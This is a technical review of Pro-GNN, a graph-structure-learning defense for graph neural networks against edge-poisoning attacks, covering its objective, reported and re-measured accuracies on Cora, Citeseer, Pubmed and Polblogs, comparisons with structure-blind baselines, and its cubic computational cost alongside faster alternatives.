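A simplified case with an exact solution shows how closeness, sparsity and smoothness settle the weight of one edge. The simplification ignores the nuclear norm and the classifier and holds the node degrees fixed. Write $s$ for the weight of an existing edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $c$ for the squared feature difference $\|x_i/\sqrt{d_i}-x_j/\sqrt{d_j}\|^2$. The edge occupies two entries of the matrix, so it contributes

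$$2(1-s)^2+2\alpha s+\lambda c\,s$$

to the objective. The slope of this expression is $-4(1-s)+2\alpha+\lambda c$, and setting it to zero gives

$$s=1-\frac{\alpha}{2}-\frac{\lambda c}{4}$$

If the result is negative, the edge settles at weight 0, which means that Pro-GNN removes it.

In the example of the database paper $v$, the genuine edge to $u$ has $c\approx0.08$ and the false edge to the machine-learning paper $w$ has $c=0.25$. With $\alpha=0.002$, the formula gives these weights:

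| $\lambda$ | Genuine edge $v$–$u$ | False edge $v$–$w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

Any $\lambda$ between about 16 and 52 removes the false edge and keeps the genuine one, while a larger value removes both. A smaller value can still correct the prediction. At $\lambda=10$ both edges remain, but the average for $v$ in the simplified GCN changes from (0.52, 0.56) to (0.58, 0.45), so $v$ is again classified as a database paper. An edge between two nodes with the same features and the same degree has $c=0$ and keeps almost its full weight at any $\lambda$, even if an attacker added it.

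Under this formula, the sparsity penalty has very little effect. Even $\alpha=0.064$, the largest value Jin and colleagues tried on Cora, would lower an edge's weight by only 0.032. The harm they observed at large $\alpha$ must therefore come from something the simplification leaves out, or from implementation details. The nuclear norm step may, for example, have already made many genuine edges so weak that a small further reduction removes them.

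For a pair of nodes with no edge in $A$, the same calculation gives $2s^2+2\alpha s+\lambda c\,s$, which is smallest at $s=0$, so an absent edge stays absent. Attackers delete genuine edges as well as adding false ones, and a defense that can only lower weights cannot restore the deleted edges. In the full method, the nuclear norm can add edges, as it did with nodes 1 and 5, and so can the classifier's loss.

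New links can also come from the smoothness penalty once the degrees are free to change. Halving every weight in $S$ also halves every degree, which leaves the normalized penalty unchanged. The penalty falls when weight moves from dissimilar neighbours to similar ones, whereas the one-edge formula suggests that it pushes all edges down together. In a graph where every node has the same degree, adding a link lowers the penalty if the dot product of its two ends' features exceeds the average dot product between those ends and their present neighbours. Pro-GNN adds the link only if this reduction outweighs the increase in the other terms.

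### What the labels add

A defender could instead work in two stages, first minimizing the objective without the classification loss and then training a GCN on the resulting graph. The filters of Wu and colleagues and of Entezari and colleagues also work in two stages. Jin and colleagues give two reasons for learning the graph and the classifier together. First, a graph that looks clean by general criteria may not be the best one for classification. Second, attackers try to raise the classification loss, so choosing edges to lower it works directly against them.

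Suppose $v$ is a paper labelled "databases". The link to $w$ raises the classifier's predicted probability of "machine learning" for $v$, which raises the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to $S_{vw}$ is then positive, so step 2 of the algorithm lowers that weight. This would work even if $w$ had nearly the same features as $v$, provided the link still raised the loss. Labels can therefore help Pro-GNN weaken a false edge that the smoothness penalty would leave alone.

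The classifier's training loss guides only part of the learned graph. Because the GCN has two layers, changing $S_{ij}$ can affect this loss only if $i$ or $j$ lies within two links of a labelled node. For other pairs, Pro-GNN has to rely on the remaining terms in its objective. Jin and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes, or about 250 papers in Cora.

The method is also circular, because the classifier used to correct the edges is trained on those same suspect edges. If the poisoning has badly disrupted its training, as in Zügner and Günnemann's test on Cora-ML, the classifier is unreliable for identifying false links. It may also learn to label its training nodes correctly despite the false edges. The training loss and its gradient are then close to zero, which leaves almost no signal for correcting $S$, even if the classifier does badly on the unlabelled nodes that the attacker cares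 about.

Learning the edges makes it easier to fit the training labels. On Cora, Pro-GNN can adjust the weights of about 3.1 million node pairs but has only some 250 training labels. Many graphs other than the original would let the classifier reproduce those labels, so the closeness term and the penalties have to narrow the choice.

Jin and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this concern. When they kept only the classification loss and the closeness term, the method worked better on lightly poisoned graphs and got worse as the share of changed edges grew. On Cora, joint learning clearly beat the two-stage version under a light attack, but the two-stage version was slightly ahead under the heaviest one. The two-stage version doesn't use the labels to learn the graph, which also prevents a badly poisoned classifier from distorting it.

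### No guarantee of finding the best graph

Pro-GNN's optimization problem is not convex, so two runs on the same poisoned graph, with different random starting weights for the classifier, can end with different learned graphs. The classification loss makes the problem non-convex, as it does for neural networks generally. The normalized smoothness penalty is not convex either, since it divides by degrees that depend on $S$. With only the closeness, sparsity and nuclear norm terms, the problem would be convex, and a suitable method could find the single best $S$ from any starting point.

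Each proximal step solves its small problem exactly for one penalty, but applying the steps one after the other does not solve the problem for both penalties together. In this scheme, Incremental Proximal Descent, which Jin and colleagues credit to Richard and colleagues, the second step can partly undo the first. In the six-node example, the first shrinking step reduced the smallest singular value from 0.41 to 0, which lowered the rank from 6 to 5. After the entries shrink by 0.1, that singular value is back at 0.15 and the rank is 6 again. Repeating the steps, ideally with a small learning rate, has to balance the two penalties. Jin and colleagues do not prove that the procedure converges, and Algorithm 1 does not specify the stopping condition.

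Even an exact minimum might not be the clean graph, because the objective only measures how close $S$ is to the received graph, how well it fits the assumptions and how well the classifier reproduces its training labels with it.

### The published code

Jin and colleagues released Pro-GNN as part of DeepRobust, their library of attacks and defenses. The paper gives ranges for the four weights but not the final values or the learning rates. According to GitPedia's copy of the instructions, these settings are in a folder of scripts, one for each experiment. The sample command there, for Polblogs with 15% of the edges changed, trains for 1,000 epochs, so in practice training stops after a fixed number of epochs, though Algorithm 1 doesn't specify when to stop.

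The paper is also inconsistent about $\gamma$. The equation for updating $S$ omits it, which would fix the weight of the classifier's loss at 1, but Algorithm 1 and the full objective include it. The omission is probably a mistake, since the experiments vary $\gamma$ over a wide range.

Pro-GNN's code stores the learned adjacency as a dense table with a trainable number for every entry, including the pairs that have no edge in $A$. A user described this on GitHub when asking how the method could handle large graphs. Cora needs about 6.2 million numbers, roughly half of them redundant because of symmetry, and a graph of 10,000 nodes needs 100 million. Dense storage suits the published algorithm because the nuclear norm step fills in small weights all over the matrix and any pair may gain an edge, but memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes.

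Anyone who runs the code on Pubmed also has to check the data split. According to a comment in the instructions, the default split into training, validation and test nodes differs from the paper's, and changing it takes a few extra lines of code. With the default split, an undefended GCN should score around 85% on the clean graph, whereas the paper reports 87.2%, a difference due only to the choice of nodes.

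## Reported gains on graphs attacked in advance

Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN on four graphs: the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and the political blog graph Polblogs. On each, they picked 10% of the nodes at random for training and another 10% for validation, and measured accuracy on the remaining 80%. This split gives the classifier far more training labels than Kipf and Welling's rule of 20 per class. Pubmed, for example, gets about 1,970 instead of 60.

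The attack always came first. Jin and colleagues poisoned a graph, trained Pro-GNN and its rivals on that same poisoned graph, and reported the average accuracy over ten runs. The rivals were an undefended GCN and four other models:

- GAT, a graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Researchers often use it as a baseline in tests of defenses.
- RGCN represents each node as a probability distribution and gives less weight to nodes with high variance.
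- GCN-Jaccard is the filter of Wu and colleagues, which deletes edges between dissimilar nodes before training.
- GCN-SVD is the low-rank approximation of Entezari and colleagues.

Jin and colleagues tuned the defenses on the validation nodes but ran the GCN and GAT with default settings, which may have slightly disadvantaged those two.

### Accuracy under Metattack

Metattack changed up to 25% of the edges, in steps of 5%. Jin and colleagues used its most destructive variant on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs. On Pubmed they used an approximation to save memory and time, so the smaller drops in accuracy there may partly reflect a weaker attack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

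| Graph | Model | No attack | 5% of edges | 25% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 83.50 | 76.55 | 47.53 |
| | Pro-GNN | 82.98 | 82.27 | 69.72 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 71.96 | 70.88 | 56.94 |
| | Pro-GNN | 73.28 | 72.93 | 68.95 |
| Polblogs | GCN | 95.69 | 73.07 | 49.23 |
| | Pro-GNN without smoothness | 93.20 | 93.29 | 63.18 |
| Pubmed | GCN | 87.19 | 83.09 | 75.50 |
| | Pro-GNN | 87.26 | 87.23 | 86.76 |

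With 5% of Cora's edges changed, Pro-GNN lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, while the GCN lost seven. At 25%, the GCN classified fewer than half of the test papers correctly, and Pro-GNN classified about 70% correctly. On clean graphs, the defense lowered accuracy only slightly, by half a point on Cora and 2.5 points on Polblogs, and not at all on the other two.

Pro-GNN beat the other defenses under heavy attack. With 25% of Cora's edges changed, GCN-Jaccard reached 60.8%, GAT 54.8%, GCN-SVD 52.1% and RGCN 50.5%. Pro-GNN's lead was much less clear under light attack. With 5% of Citeseer's edges changed, it scored 72.9%, the same as GAT, which does no graph cleaning.

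Pro-GNN showed both its largest gain under light attack and its steepest fall on Polblogs. At 5% it was 20 points ahead of the GCN. Its accuracy then dropped from 93.3% to 89.4%, 86.0%, 79.6% and 63.2%, with more than half of the loss in the last step. Accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points at 20%. On Cora, Pro-GNN without the smoothness penalty had a similar spread at the same budget (5.8 points, against 1.6 for the full method). Some spread is expected with a non-convex objective, but a defender trains the model once and may get one of the bad runs.

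### How much of the gain comes from ignoring the edges

For the 25% budget, Jin and colleagues also trained the structure-blind baseline. On Cora it scored 62.12%, well above the undefended GCN. Discarding the poisoned graph would therefore have achieved

$$\frac{62.12-47.53}{69.72-47.53}=\frac{14.59}{22.19}\approx 66\%$$

of Pro-GNN's improvement over the GCN. The same calculation for all four graphs gives:

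| Graph, 25% of edges changed | Structure-blind accuracy | Points gained over GCN by ignoring the edges | Further points gained by Pro-GNN | Share of the gain available without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62.12 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 66% |
| Citeseer | 63.75 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Polblogs | 51.79 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 18% |
| Pubmed | 84.14 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 77% |

(Jin and colleagues give Pro-GNN's accuracy on Pubmed as 86.76% in one place and 86.86% in another. The choice changes the share by less than one point.)

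Pro-GNN did extract something useful from a heavily poisoned graph, but on the three citation graphs, a network that ignored the citations could achieve most of its reported gain. On Cora at 25% poisoning, all four rival methods scored below that network, as did Pro-GNN without the smoothness penalty.

Pro-GNN compares better at smaller budgets. The structure-blind network scores 62.12% on Cora at every budget, and the GCN stays above that level until the budget reaches somewhere between 15% and 20%. A sensible baseline is the better of these two simple models, since a defender could choose between them by their accuracy on the validation nodes.

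| Cora, share of edges changed | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 76.55 | 70.39 | 65.10 | 59.56 | 47.53 |
| Structure-blind network | 62.12 | 62.12 | 62.12 | 62.12 | 62.12 |
| Pro-GNN | 82.27 | 79.03 | 76.40 | 73.32 | 69.72 |
| Pro-GNN's lead over the better simple option | 5.7 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

By this measure, Pro-GNN helped most at moderate attack budgets, where it gained about 11 points. That is a substantial gain, though half of Pro-GNN's 22-point lead over the GCN at a 25% budget.

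Pubmed is a poor test of a graph defense, at least with this many labels. Even on the clean graph, the GCN beats the structure-blind network by only three points, and a 5% attack pushes it below that network. Pro-GNN preserved most of those three points. On Polblogs, by contrast, the structure-blind network performs close to chance, so nearly everything Pro-GNN achieved must have come from the edges and the labels.

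Without this baseline, a defense can look perfect only because it discards the graph. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* scores defenses by misclassification rate, the share of correctly classified target nodes that an attack flips. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages where linked pages often belong to different classes, the similarity-based defense GNNGuard deleted every edge, and its misclassification rate was then zero under every attack.

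### Nettack and random edges

For Nettack, Jin and colleagues chose test nodes with more than ten links and allowed one to five changes per node. On Pubmed they sampled a tenth of these nodes to save time. Pro-GNN was the most accurate model in most cases. The largest gain they mention is on Citeseer with five changes per node, where Pro-GNN beat the GCN by 23 points and every other defense by at least 11.

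The choice of target nodes matters here. A node with more than ten links is unusual in Cora, where the average is about four, and five changes amount to less than half of its links. Well-connected nodes are also the hardest to attack. Across seven attacks on undefended models, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports misclassification rates of only 5% to 28% for the highest-degree targets, while nodes with few links were much more vulnerable. Pro-GNN's results under Nettack therefore do not cover the nodes that most need protection. (The usual practice since Nettack has its own bias. It picks targets mainly by how confidently the model classifies them, which tends to leave out well-connected nodes and makes attacks look stronger.)

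In the last test, Jin and colleagues added random edges, up to the number already in the graph. Pro-GNN consistently performed best. Random edges are not chosen to do harm, so the test measures tolerance of noise more than resistance to an attacker.

### What each part contributes

When Jin and colleagues switched on one component at a time, the nuclear norm helped most. Removing one component from the full method can give a different result, because the others may compensate. Jin and colleagues report this second test for feature smoothness at every budget. On Cora, removing the smoothness penalty made little difference at budgets up to 15%, and at 5% the method did slightly better without it (82.8% against 82.3%). The penalty raised accuracy by 4.5 points at 20% and by 13.2 points at 25%.

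Those 13.2 points are more than half of Pro-GNN's lead over the GCN at that budget, and without them Pro-GNN falls to 56.5%, below the network that ignores graph structure. The low-rank penalty may be the best single component, but under the heaviest attack on Cora, Pro-GNN also needed the node features to beat that network, and Jin and colleagues assume the attacker has not changed those features. On Citeseer, the smoothness penalty added 2.6 points at the 25% budget, and on Pubmed it added almost nothing at any budget.

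They also compared joint learning with the two-stage version, which cleans the graph without using the labels.

| Cora, share of edges changed | 5% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 73.70 | 75.38 | 70.57 |
| Joint learning | 82.27 | 76.40 | 69.72 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that joint learning helps defend against attacks. The table supports this for light attacks, where joint learning leads by 8.6 points. The lead shrinks to one point by 15%, and at 25% the two-stage version is ahead by 0.85 points, less than the standard deviation of the joint method's runs (1.69).

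The two-stage version's 73.70% is oddly low. A GCN trained on the same poisoned graph without any cleaning scores 76.55%, and the two-stage version itself scores higher on a graph with three times as many changed edges. Cleaning by general criteria seems to have removed too much from a graph that had little wrong with it. Joint learning may have prevented this, since removing useful edges raises the classifier's loss. But the two-stage version's penalties may also have been too strong for a light attack, in which case better tuning would close part of the gap.

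### The weights of adversarial edges

To check whether Pro-GNN had found the adversarial edges, Jin and colleagues plotted the weights it learned for normal and adversarial edges after Metattack. In the two graphs they show, Pubmed and Polblogs, the adversarial edges had much smaller weights.

The Polblogs result is the more informative of the two. Pro-GNN could not use feature similarity there, and the sparsity penalty treats all edges alike, so the difference must come from the nuclear norm and the classifier's loss. This fits the idea that Metattack's edges disturb the low-rank structure of a graph with two tightly connected political camps. The result also shows that Pro-GNN does not rely only on node features, at least when the attack isn't designed to resemble normal structure.

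The plots do not cover Cora or Citeseer, where the smoothness penalty made more difference. They also leave out genuine edges that the attacker deleted, because this kind of comparison covers only edges present in the poisoned graph.

### Later measurements

Researchers who propose a new defense usually compare it with Pro-GNN, so later figures for Pro-GNN are available. Like the 2020 figures, they come from people with a reason to make their own method look good. In *β-GNN*, Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025) used the same proportions of training, validation and test nodes as Jin and colleagues. The accuracies below are for Metattack with 20% of Cora's edges changed, except the structure-blind figure for 2020, which comes from the 25% test.

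| Cora, 20% of edges changed | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.56 | 58.73 |
| RGCN | 59.27 | 57.71 |
| GCN-SVD | 58.94 | 61.45 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 65.71 | 74.07 |
| Pro-GNN | 73.32 | 57.11 |
| Structure-blind network | 62.12 | 63.30 |

The undefended GCN scored almost the same both times, so the attack was probably about equally strong. Yet Pro-GNN scored 16 points lower than in the original result, below the undefended GCN and six points below the network that ignores graph structure. GCN-Jaccard, which filters the edges in one pass, gained eight points and easily overtook Pro-GNN.

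The most likely explanation is a difference in settings. Aslan and colleagues ran the rival defenses with the settings suggested for DeepRobust, which may differ from those in the scripts for the original experiments, and Pro-GNN is sensitive to the weight on the nuclear norm. Pro-GNN's accuracy on the clean graph was also higher in 2025 (84.7% against 83.0%), which would be consistent with settings that clean the graph less. This doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, but it suggests that someone who uses Pro-GNN without tuning it may get no protection, and a defender facing an unknown attack has no published script to take settings from.

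Aslan and colleagues found that Pro-GNN modestly outperformed the GCN under Nettack with five changes per target node in Cora, classifying 58.6% of the targets correctly compared with 52.8%. The structure-blind network classified 60.2% correctly, and GCN-Jaccard 64.1%. For this test they used attacked graphs released by earlier researchers, including Jin and colleagues, so the attack is unlikely to explain the difference from the original results.

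They also tested two heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel. On Chameleon, under the 20% Metattack, Pro-GNN reached 54.9% and the GCN 51.5%. On Squirrel, Pro-GNN reached only 48.2% before any attack, compared with 58.4% for the GCN. After the attack, Pro-GNN fell to 30.1%, below the 33.8% of the network that ignores graph structure. Some harm was to be expected, since the smoothness assumption fits such graphs badly.

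*Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a second set of figures, for noise rather than an optimized attack. The researchers scrambled the features of up to half of the nodes, linked those nodes to others with features similar to the scrambled ones, corrupted some training labels and added random edges. This breaks two of Pro-GNN's assumptions, that the features are correct and that the labels are correct.

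On Cora, Pro-GNN still scored 85.3% on the clean graph and 66.4% at the highest noise level, the best result among the ten existing methods in the comparison. But on two graphs of Amazon products it fell from 90.1% to 48.9% and from 83.9% to 43.3%, and only one of the other nine methods did worse. For most of the other methods, In and colleagues tuned the settings on each graph, but they ran Pro-GNN from its published script because they found no guidance on tuning in its paper. The original Pro-GNN experiments included neither product graph, so these drops could reflect a real weakness or, again, its settings.

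*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, the most careful recent comparison, covers seven attacks and more than 453,000 training runs. It cites Pro-GNN but does not include it among the nine defenses tested. It also tests only attacks on chosen nodes, so it has no results for Metattack. It does include two of Pro-GNN's old rivals, GCN-Jaccard and RGCN. Averaged over the three citation graphs, five changes per target node caused GCN-Jaccard to misclassify 51% of the targets and RGCN 56%, compared with 18% for GNNGuard, the best defense, so Pro-GNN may have beaten rivals that were not very strong.

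### Data splits and tuning

Papers report different accuracies for Pro-GNN even on the clean Cora graph. Jin and colleagues report 83.0%, Aslan and colleagues 84.7%, and In and colleagues 85.3%, all with 10% of the nodes for training. The choice of training nodes alone can account for a difference of this size. On Pubmed, an undefended GCN loses two points with the code's default split, which is nearly as much as Pro-GNN's whole lead over the network that ignores graph structure.

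Results under attack vary even more. On Cora with 25% of the edges changed by Metattack, the undefended GCN scores 47.5% in the Pro-GNN paper but 38.4% in a survey by Jin, Li and colleagues from the same year. A gap of two or three points between results from different papers therefore means very little, but Pro-GNN's 16-point drop between 2020 and 2025 is too large to dismiss as variation between papers.

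*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* tries to remove these sources of error by using five random splits with three runs on each, and tuning every model, defended or not, on clean data before the attack. For one combination of attack and undefended network, tuning changed the misclassification rate by 15 points on average. Because Jin and colleagues left the GCN untuned, their comparison mixes the effect of cleaning the graph with the effect of tuning.

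### Attacks computed on another model

Even if the 2020 experiment were perfectly repeatable, it would test only transfer attacks. Such a test takes little compute and is easy to share, but it puts the undefended GCN at a disadvantage because that model closely resembles the attacker's surrogate.

Results in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* show how much an attack can lose when the model changes. One of its attacks is a deliberately naive baseline that uses no gradients and no surrogate, and picks edges by the degrees and features of the nodes. On Pubmed, poisoning with a single change per target misclassified the following shares of the target nodes:

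| Attack | Undefended GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 34.1% | 4.4% |
| Naive baseline | 9.7% | 6.5% |

Nettack's careful choice of edge made it more than three times as effective as the naive attack against the GCN, but this advantage disappeared against GNNGuard, where the difference between 4.4% and 6.5% is within the variation between runs. The pattern extends beyond Pubmed. In 18 of 45 poisoning tests against defended models, the naive attack did more damage than any of the optimized ones.

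GNNGuard's 4.4% may mean that the defense leaves an attacker few harmful edges to choose from, or only that Nettack was optimizing against a different model. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* does not test which explanation is right, as it explicitly leaves out attacks built to get around a particular defense. Jin and colleagues did not run such attacks either. They showed, with settings tuned for the purpose, that Pro-GNN resists edges chosen to hurt a GCN.

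## Computational cost and attempts to reduce it

A plain GCN stores only the edges that exist, so its memory use and running time grow with the number of edges. Pro-GNN stores a matrix with a weight for every pair of nodes and decomposes the whole matrix each time it updates the graph. Doubling the number of nodes therefore quadruples the memory needed and makes each decomposition take about eight times as long.

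### The cost of one graph update

Aslan and colleagues put Pro-GNN's training time at

$$O\big(T(N^3+KMN)\big)$$

for $T$ iterations on a graph with $N$ nodes and $M$ edges, using a classifier with $K$ layers. The $N^3$ comes from the singular value decomposition that precedes the shrinking of the singular values. GCN-SVD also decomposes the adjacency matrix, but only once, before training. Pro-GNN does it at every graph update, so a run with 1,000 updates needs 1,000 decompositions. Jin and colleagues allow several classifier steps between updates, which makes decompositions less frequent but no cheaper.

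Because the learned matrix is dense, the classifier can't take advantage of the original graph's sparsity. A GCN processes about 108,000 nonzero entries, including self-loops, to average features over neighbours once on the original Pubmed graph. With a dense matrix, it processes all 389 million entries, about 3,600 times as many. Running time increases by a smaller factor because graphics cards handle dense matrices efficiently. On a large graph, the decomposition still takes most of the running time.

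The smoothness penalty adds further computation, because comparing the features of all pairs of nodes takes about $N^2F$ multiplications, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $F$ is the number of features. On Cora, with 2,485 nodes and 1,433 features, that is more than half of $N^3$. Since the features never change, an implementation could compute the dot products between feature vectors once and reuse them, but storing them would take another $N$-by-$N$ table.

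### Memory

At 4 bytes per entry, one copy of $S$ for Pubmed takes $19{,}717^2\times4$ bytes, or about 1.6 GB. The table shows the same calculation for other graphs, and the work for one decomposition if it grows exactly as $N^3$. Computers is a graph of Amazon products, and ogbn-arxiv is a large citation graph.

| Graph | Nodes | One copy of $S$ | Work per decomposition (Cora = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
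| Cora | 2,485 | 25 MB | 1 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 108 MB | 9 |
| Computers | 13,381 | 0.72 GB | 156 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB | 500 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 316,000 |

A list of Pubmed's edges, by contrast, takes about 1 MB, and a list of ogbn-arxiv's takes about 28 MB.

During training, a straightforward implementation holds seven matrices the size of $S$: the received graph $A$, the learned graph $S$, its gradient, its normalized version, the two factors $U$ and $V$ of the decomposition, and the matrix rebuilt from them. Together they take about 11 GB on Pubmed and 800 GB on ogbn-arxiv. The decomposition also needs working space, and computing gradients requires storing intermediate results, so a 16 GB graphics card can run out of memory on Pubmed even though it could hold ten copies of $S$.

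Storing only half of the symmetric matrix would halve the memory it needs. This might be enough to fit Pubmed on a given GPU, but it would make no practical difference for ogbn-arxiv.

### Measured running times

In and colleagues timed several defenses on Cora at the highest noise level they tested. Pro-GNN took 702 seconds, at 1.77 seconds per epoch. RSGNN, which also learns a graph but by encouraging links between nodes with similar features, took 160 seconds, at 0.16 seconds per epoch. AirGNN, which leaves the edges unchanged and corrects for noisy features, took 21 seconds. In and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 24 GB RTX 3090 card and probably used it for these timings too.

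A single Pro-GNN run on Cora takes twelve minutes, which is tolerable, but tuning takes much longer because the method has four weights to set. Trying every combination of five values for each weight would take 625 runs, or about five days. This may be one reason other researchers tend to run Pro-GNN with published settings.

Aslan and colleagues report that Pro-GNN took almost two days on Squirrel, using an RTX 5000 card with 16 GB of memory. This is much longer than the Cora timing would suggest. Squirrel has about twice as many nodes as Cora, so a run with the same number of epochs should take about nine times as long, or a little under two hours. The cards differ and the number of epochs may too, but the two days probably cover more than one run. Aslan and colleagues say this was the time needed to produce their reported results, which are averages over repeated runs. Ten runs of that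 length would take about 18 hours, and the researchers tested Pro-GNN on both clean and attacked versions of the graph.

### Whether 10,000 nodes is the limit

Aslan and colleagues conclude that methods with cubic cost become impractical above 10,000 nodes, but Jin and colleagues had already published Pro-GNN results on Pubmed, which has almost twice that many.

The figure of 10,000 is best read as a rough estimate for one kind of hardware. In tests by Aslan and colleagues, Pro-GNN finished on Squirrel, which has 5,201 nodes, and ran out of memory on Pubmed, but they tested no graph of a size in between. GCN-SVD and RGCN also ran out of memory on Pubmed, though Jin and colleagues had reported Pubmed results for both. All three methods had worked on Pubmed before, so Aslan and colleagues probably used a graphics card with less memory or implementations that needed more. Using a 24 GB card,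 In and colleagues trained Pro-GNN on Computers, which has 13,381 nodes. Pro-GNN ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv, as did six of the nine other existing methods they compared. A single copy of $S$ for that graph takes 115 GB, more than an ordinary graphics card can hold.

The Pubmed experiments are harder to explain. With cubic scaling, the 12 minutes on Cora would grow by a factor of 500, to about four days per run. The main Pubmed results cover two versions of Pro-GNN at six attack levels with ten runs each. Those 120 runs would take well over a year on one graphics card. Jin and colleagues report neither running times nor hardware. Cubic scaling from a small graph may overestimate the time, because small matrices do not use a graphics card's full capacity. Still, the Pubmed experiments probably needed a faster approximation, fewer graph updates or many machines.

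### Computing only the largest singular values

The most direct way to reduce computation is to calculate only the $k$ largest singular values and their singular vectors. For a dense matrix, this truncated decomposition takes on the order of $kN^2$ operations instead of $N^3$, which is roughly 400 times fewer on Pubmed with $k=50$.

The truncation probably changes Pro-GNN's result. It would make no difference if it removed only singular values below $\eta\beta$, which the shrinking step discards anyway, but this threshold is usually small. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\beta=5$, the highest value that Jin and colleagues tried, it is only 0.05. The clean Cora graph has 2,192 nonzero singular values, most of which are probably larger than that. Keeping only 50 of them would abruptly remove patterns that Pro-GNN weakens gradually while the classifier's loss and the closeness term counteract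 the shrinking.

In tests by Aslan and colleagues, GCN-SVD's hard cutoff lowered accuracy on the clean Cora graph from 83.6% to 78.4%. On the clean Squirrel graph, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 32.0%, slightly below that of the network that ignores the edges. Truncation evidently discarded nearly everything the GCN had learned from Squirrel's edges.

Truncation saves memory only if the program keeps the factors separate. The factors for $k=50$ on Pubmed take about 8 MB, but multiplying them recreates the full 1.6 GB matrix. Aslan and colleagues list GCN-SVD's memory use as $O(kN+M)$, which should be small, yet the method ran out of memory on Pubmed. The code may well compute the full decomposition or rebuild the dense matrix.

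*Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) uses the truncated decomposition only as a starting point, then learns a sparse, low-rank graph together with the classifier, so the labels can still influence the edges. This avoids optimizing a full dense matrix, but the initial cutoff determines which patterns are available for learning.

### Splitting the graph into two parts

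*Speedup Robust Graph Structure Learning with Low-Rank Information* (2021) introduces LRGNN, which separates the adjacency matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part:

$$A\approx L_r+E$$

The low-rank part $L_r$ should capture the community structure, and the sparse part $E$ should collect the entries that do not fit it, including the attacker's edges. LRGNN minimizes the rank of $L_r$ while suppressing $E$. The six-node example with self-loops splits perfectly into $L_r$, which contains the two triangles and has rank 2, and $E$, which contains only the false edge.

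Pro-GNN finds the low-rank structure by repeatedly shrinking a full matrix. LRGNN assumes from the outset that the structure is low-rank and uses this to speed up the optimization. An $N \times N$ matrix of known rank $r$ can be written as the product of two thin matrices with $r$ columns each, which requires storing $2Nr$ numbers instead of $N^2$. For ogbn-arxiv and a rank of 50, this would take 68 MB instead of 115 GB. LRGNN also has a sparse variant that reduces memory further.

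The paper's abstract claims robustness comparable to that of the best existing defenses, achieved "much more efficiently" and with a significant advantage on large graphs, but it gives no speed-up factor.

LRGNN gives up some ability to keep unusual but genuine edges. A paper that cites work in another field creates an adjacency matrix entry that fits the community pattern no better than an attacker's edge does. Both entries tend to end up in the sparse part, which LRGNN suppresses. Pro-GNN's low-rank penalty has the same bias, but its closeness term also favours keeping every received edge.

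### Learning fewer edge weights

A defense can instead learn weights only for the edges in the received graph. For Pubmed, this reduces the number of weights from 389 million to 44,338 and lets the classifier use a sparse matrix again. The defense then cannot restore deleted edges, but this trade-off may often be worthwhile because most attacks mainly add edges.

Limiting the number of adjustable weights doesn't by itself remove the cubic running time. A matrix with only 44,338 adjustable weights still has 19,717 rows and columns, and a full decomposition still takes on the order of $N^3$ operations. To get the full speedup, the defender must also drop or approximate the nuclear norm, which is Pro-GNN's most useful single component.

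In and colleagues' own method, DA-GNN, is a compromise and has no low-rank penalty. Before training, it finds the $k$ nodes most similar to each node, based on the nodes and their surroundings, and adds these pairs to the existing edges. DA-GNN then scores only these candidate pairs, so the computation needed for scoring grows with the number of candidates instead of $N^2$. Training can restore a deleted edge only if its two nodes were similar enough to become a candidate pair.

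The number of candidates varies greatly between graphs. In and colleagues used $k=300$ for some versions of Cora, which is 12% of all the nodes, so the saving over scoring every pair is modest. They set $k$ to zero for ogbn-arxiv, the largest graph, so DA-GNN considered only the edges it had received there and could not restore missing ones.

### GARNET and reduced-rank topology learning

*GARNET* builds a new sparse graph instead of adjusting the old one. It first computes a spectral embedding, which gives each node a few coordinates based on the graph's dominant patterns. Nodes with similar roles in those patterns get similar coordinates, which GARNET uses to construct a base graph. It then treats this graph as a probabilistic model of how the nodes' values depend on each other and keeps only the edges that contribute most to the model's likelihood. Any ordinary GNN can train on the result.

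The method needs only the dominant patterns and never forms a dense matrix, so its time and memory grow almost linearly with the size of the graph. *GARNET* reports running up to 14.7 times faster than earlier defenses on graphs such as Cora and Squirrel. It also reports results on a graph with millions of nodes, whereas earlier defenses ran out of memory at 20,000. The 14.7 is a best case on small graphs, and the slower growth matters more. A defense 14.7 times faster than Pro-GNN, but with running time that still grew with the cube of the number of nodes, could handle a graph only about 2.5 times as large in the same time.

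GARNET finishes the graph before it trains the classifier, so it loses the guidance from labels that helped Pro-GNN under light attacks. It also relies more on the low-rank assumption than Pro-GNN does, because the dominant patterns determine which edges the new graph can contain.

### Leaving the graph alone

Aslan and colleagues avoid the cost by not cleaning the graph at all. Their β-GNN averages the predictions of a GNN and a structure-blind network, and learns during training how much weight to give each:

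$$\hat y=\beta\,\hat y_{\text{GNN}}+(1-\beta)\,\hat y_{\text{features only}}$$

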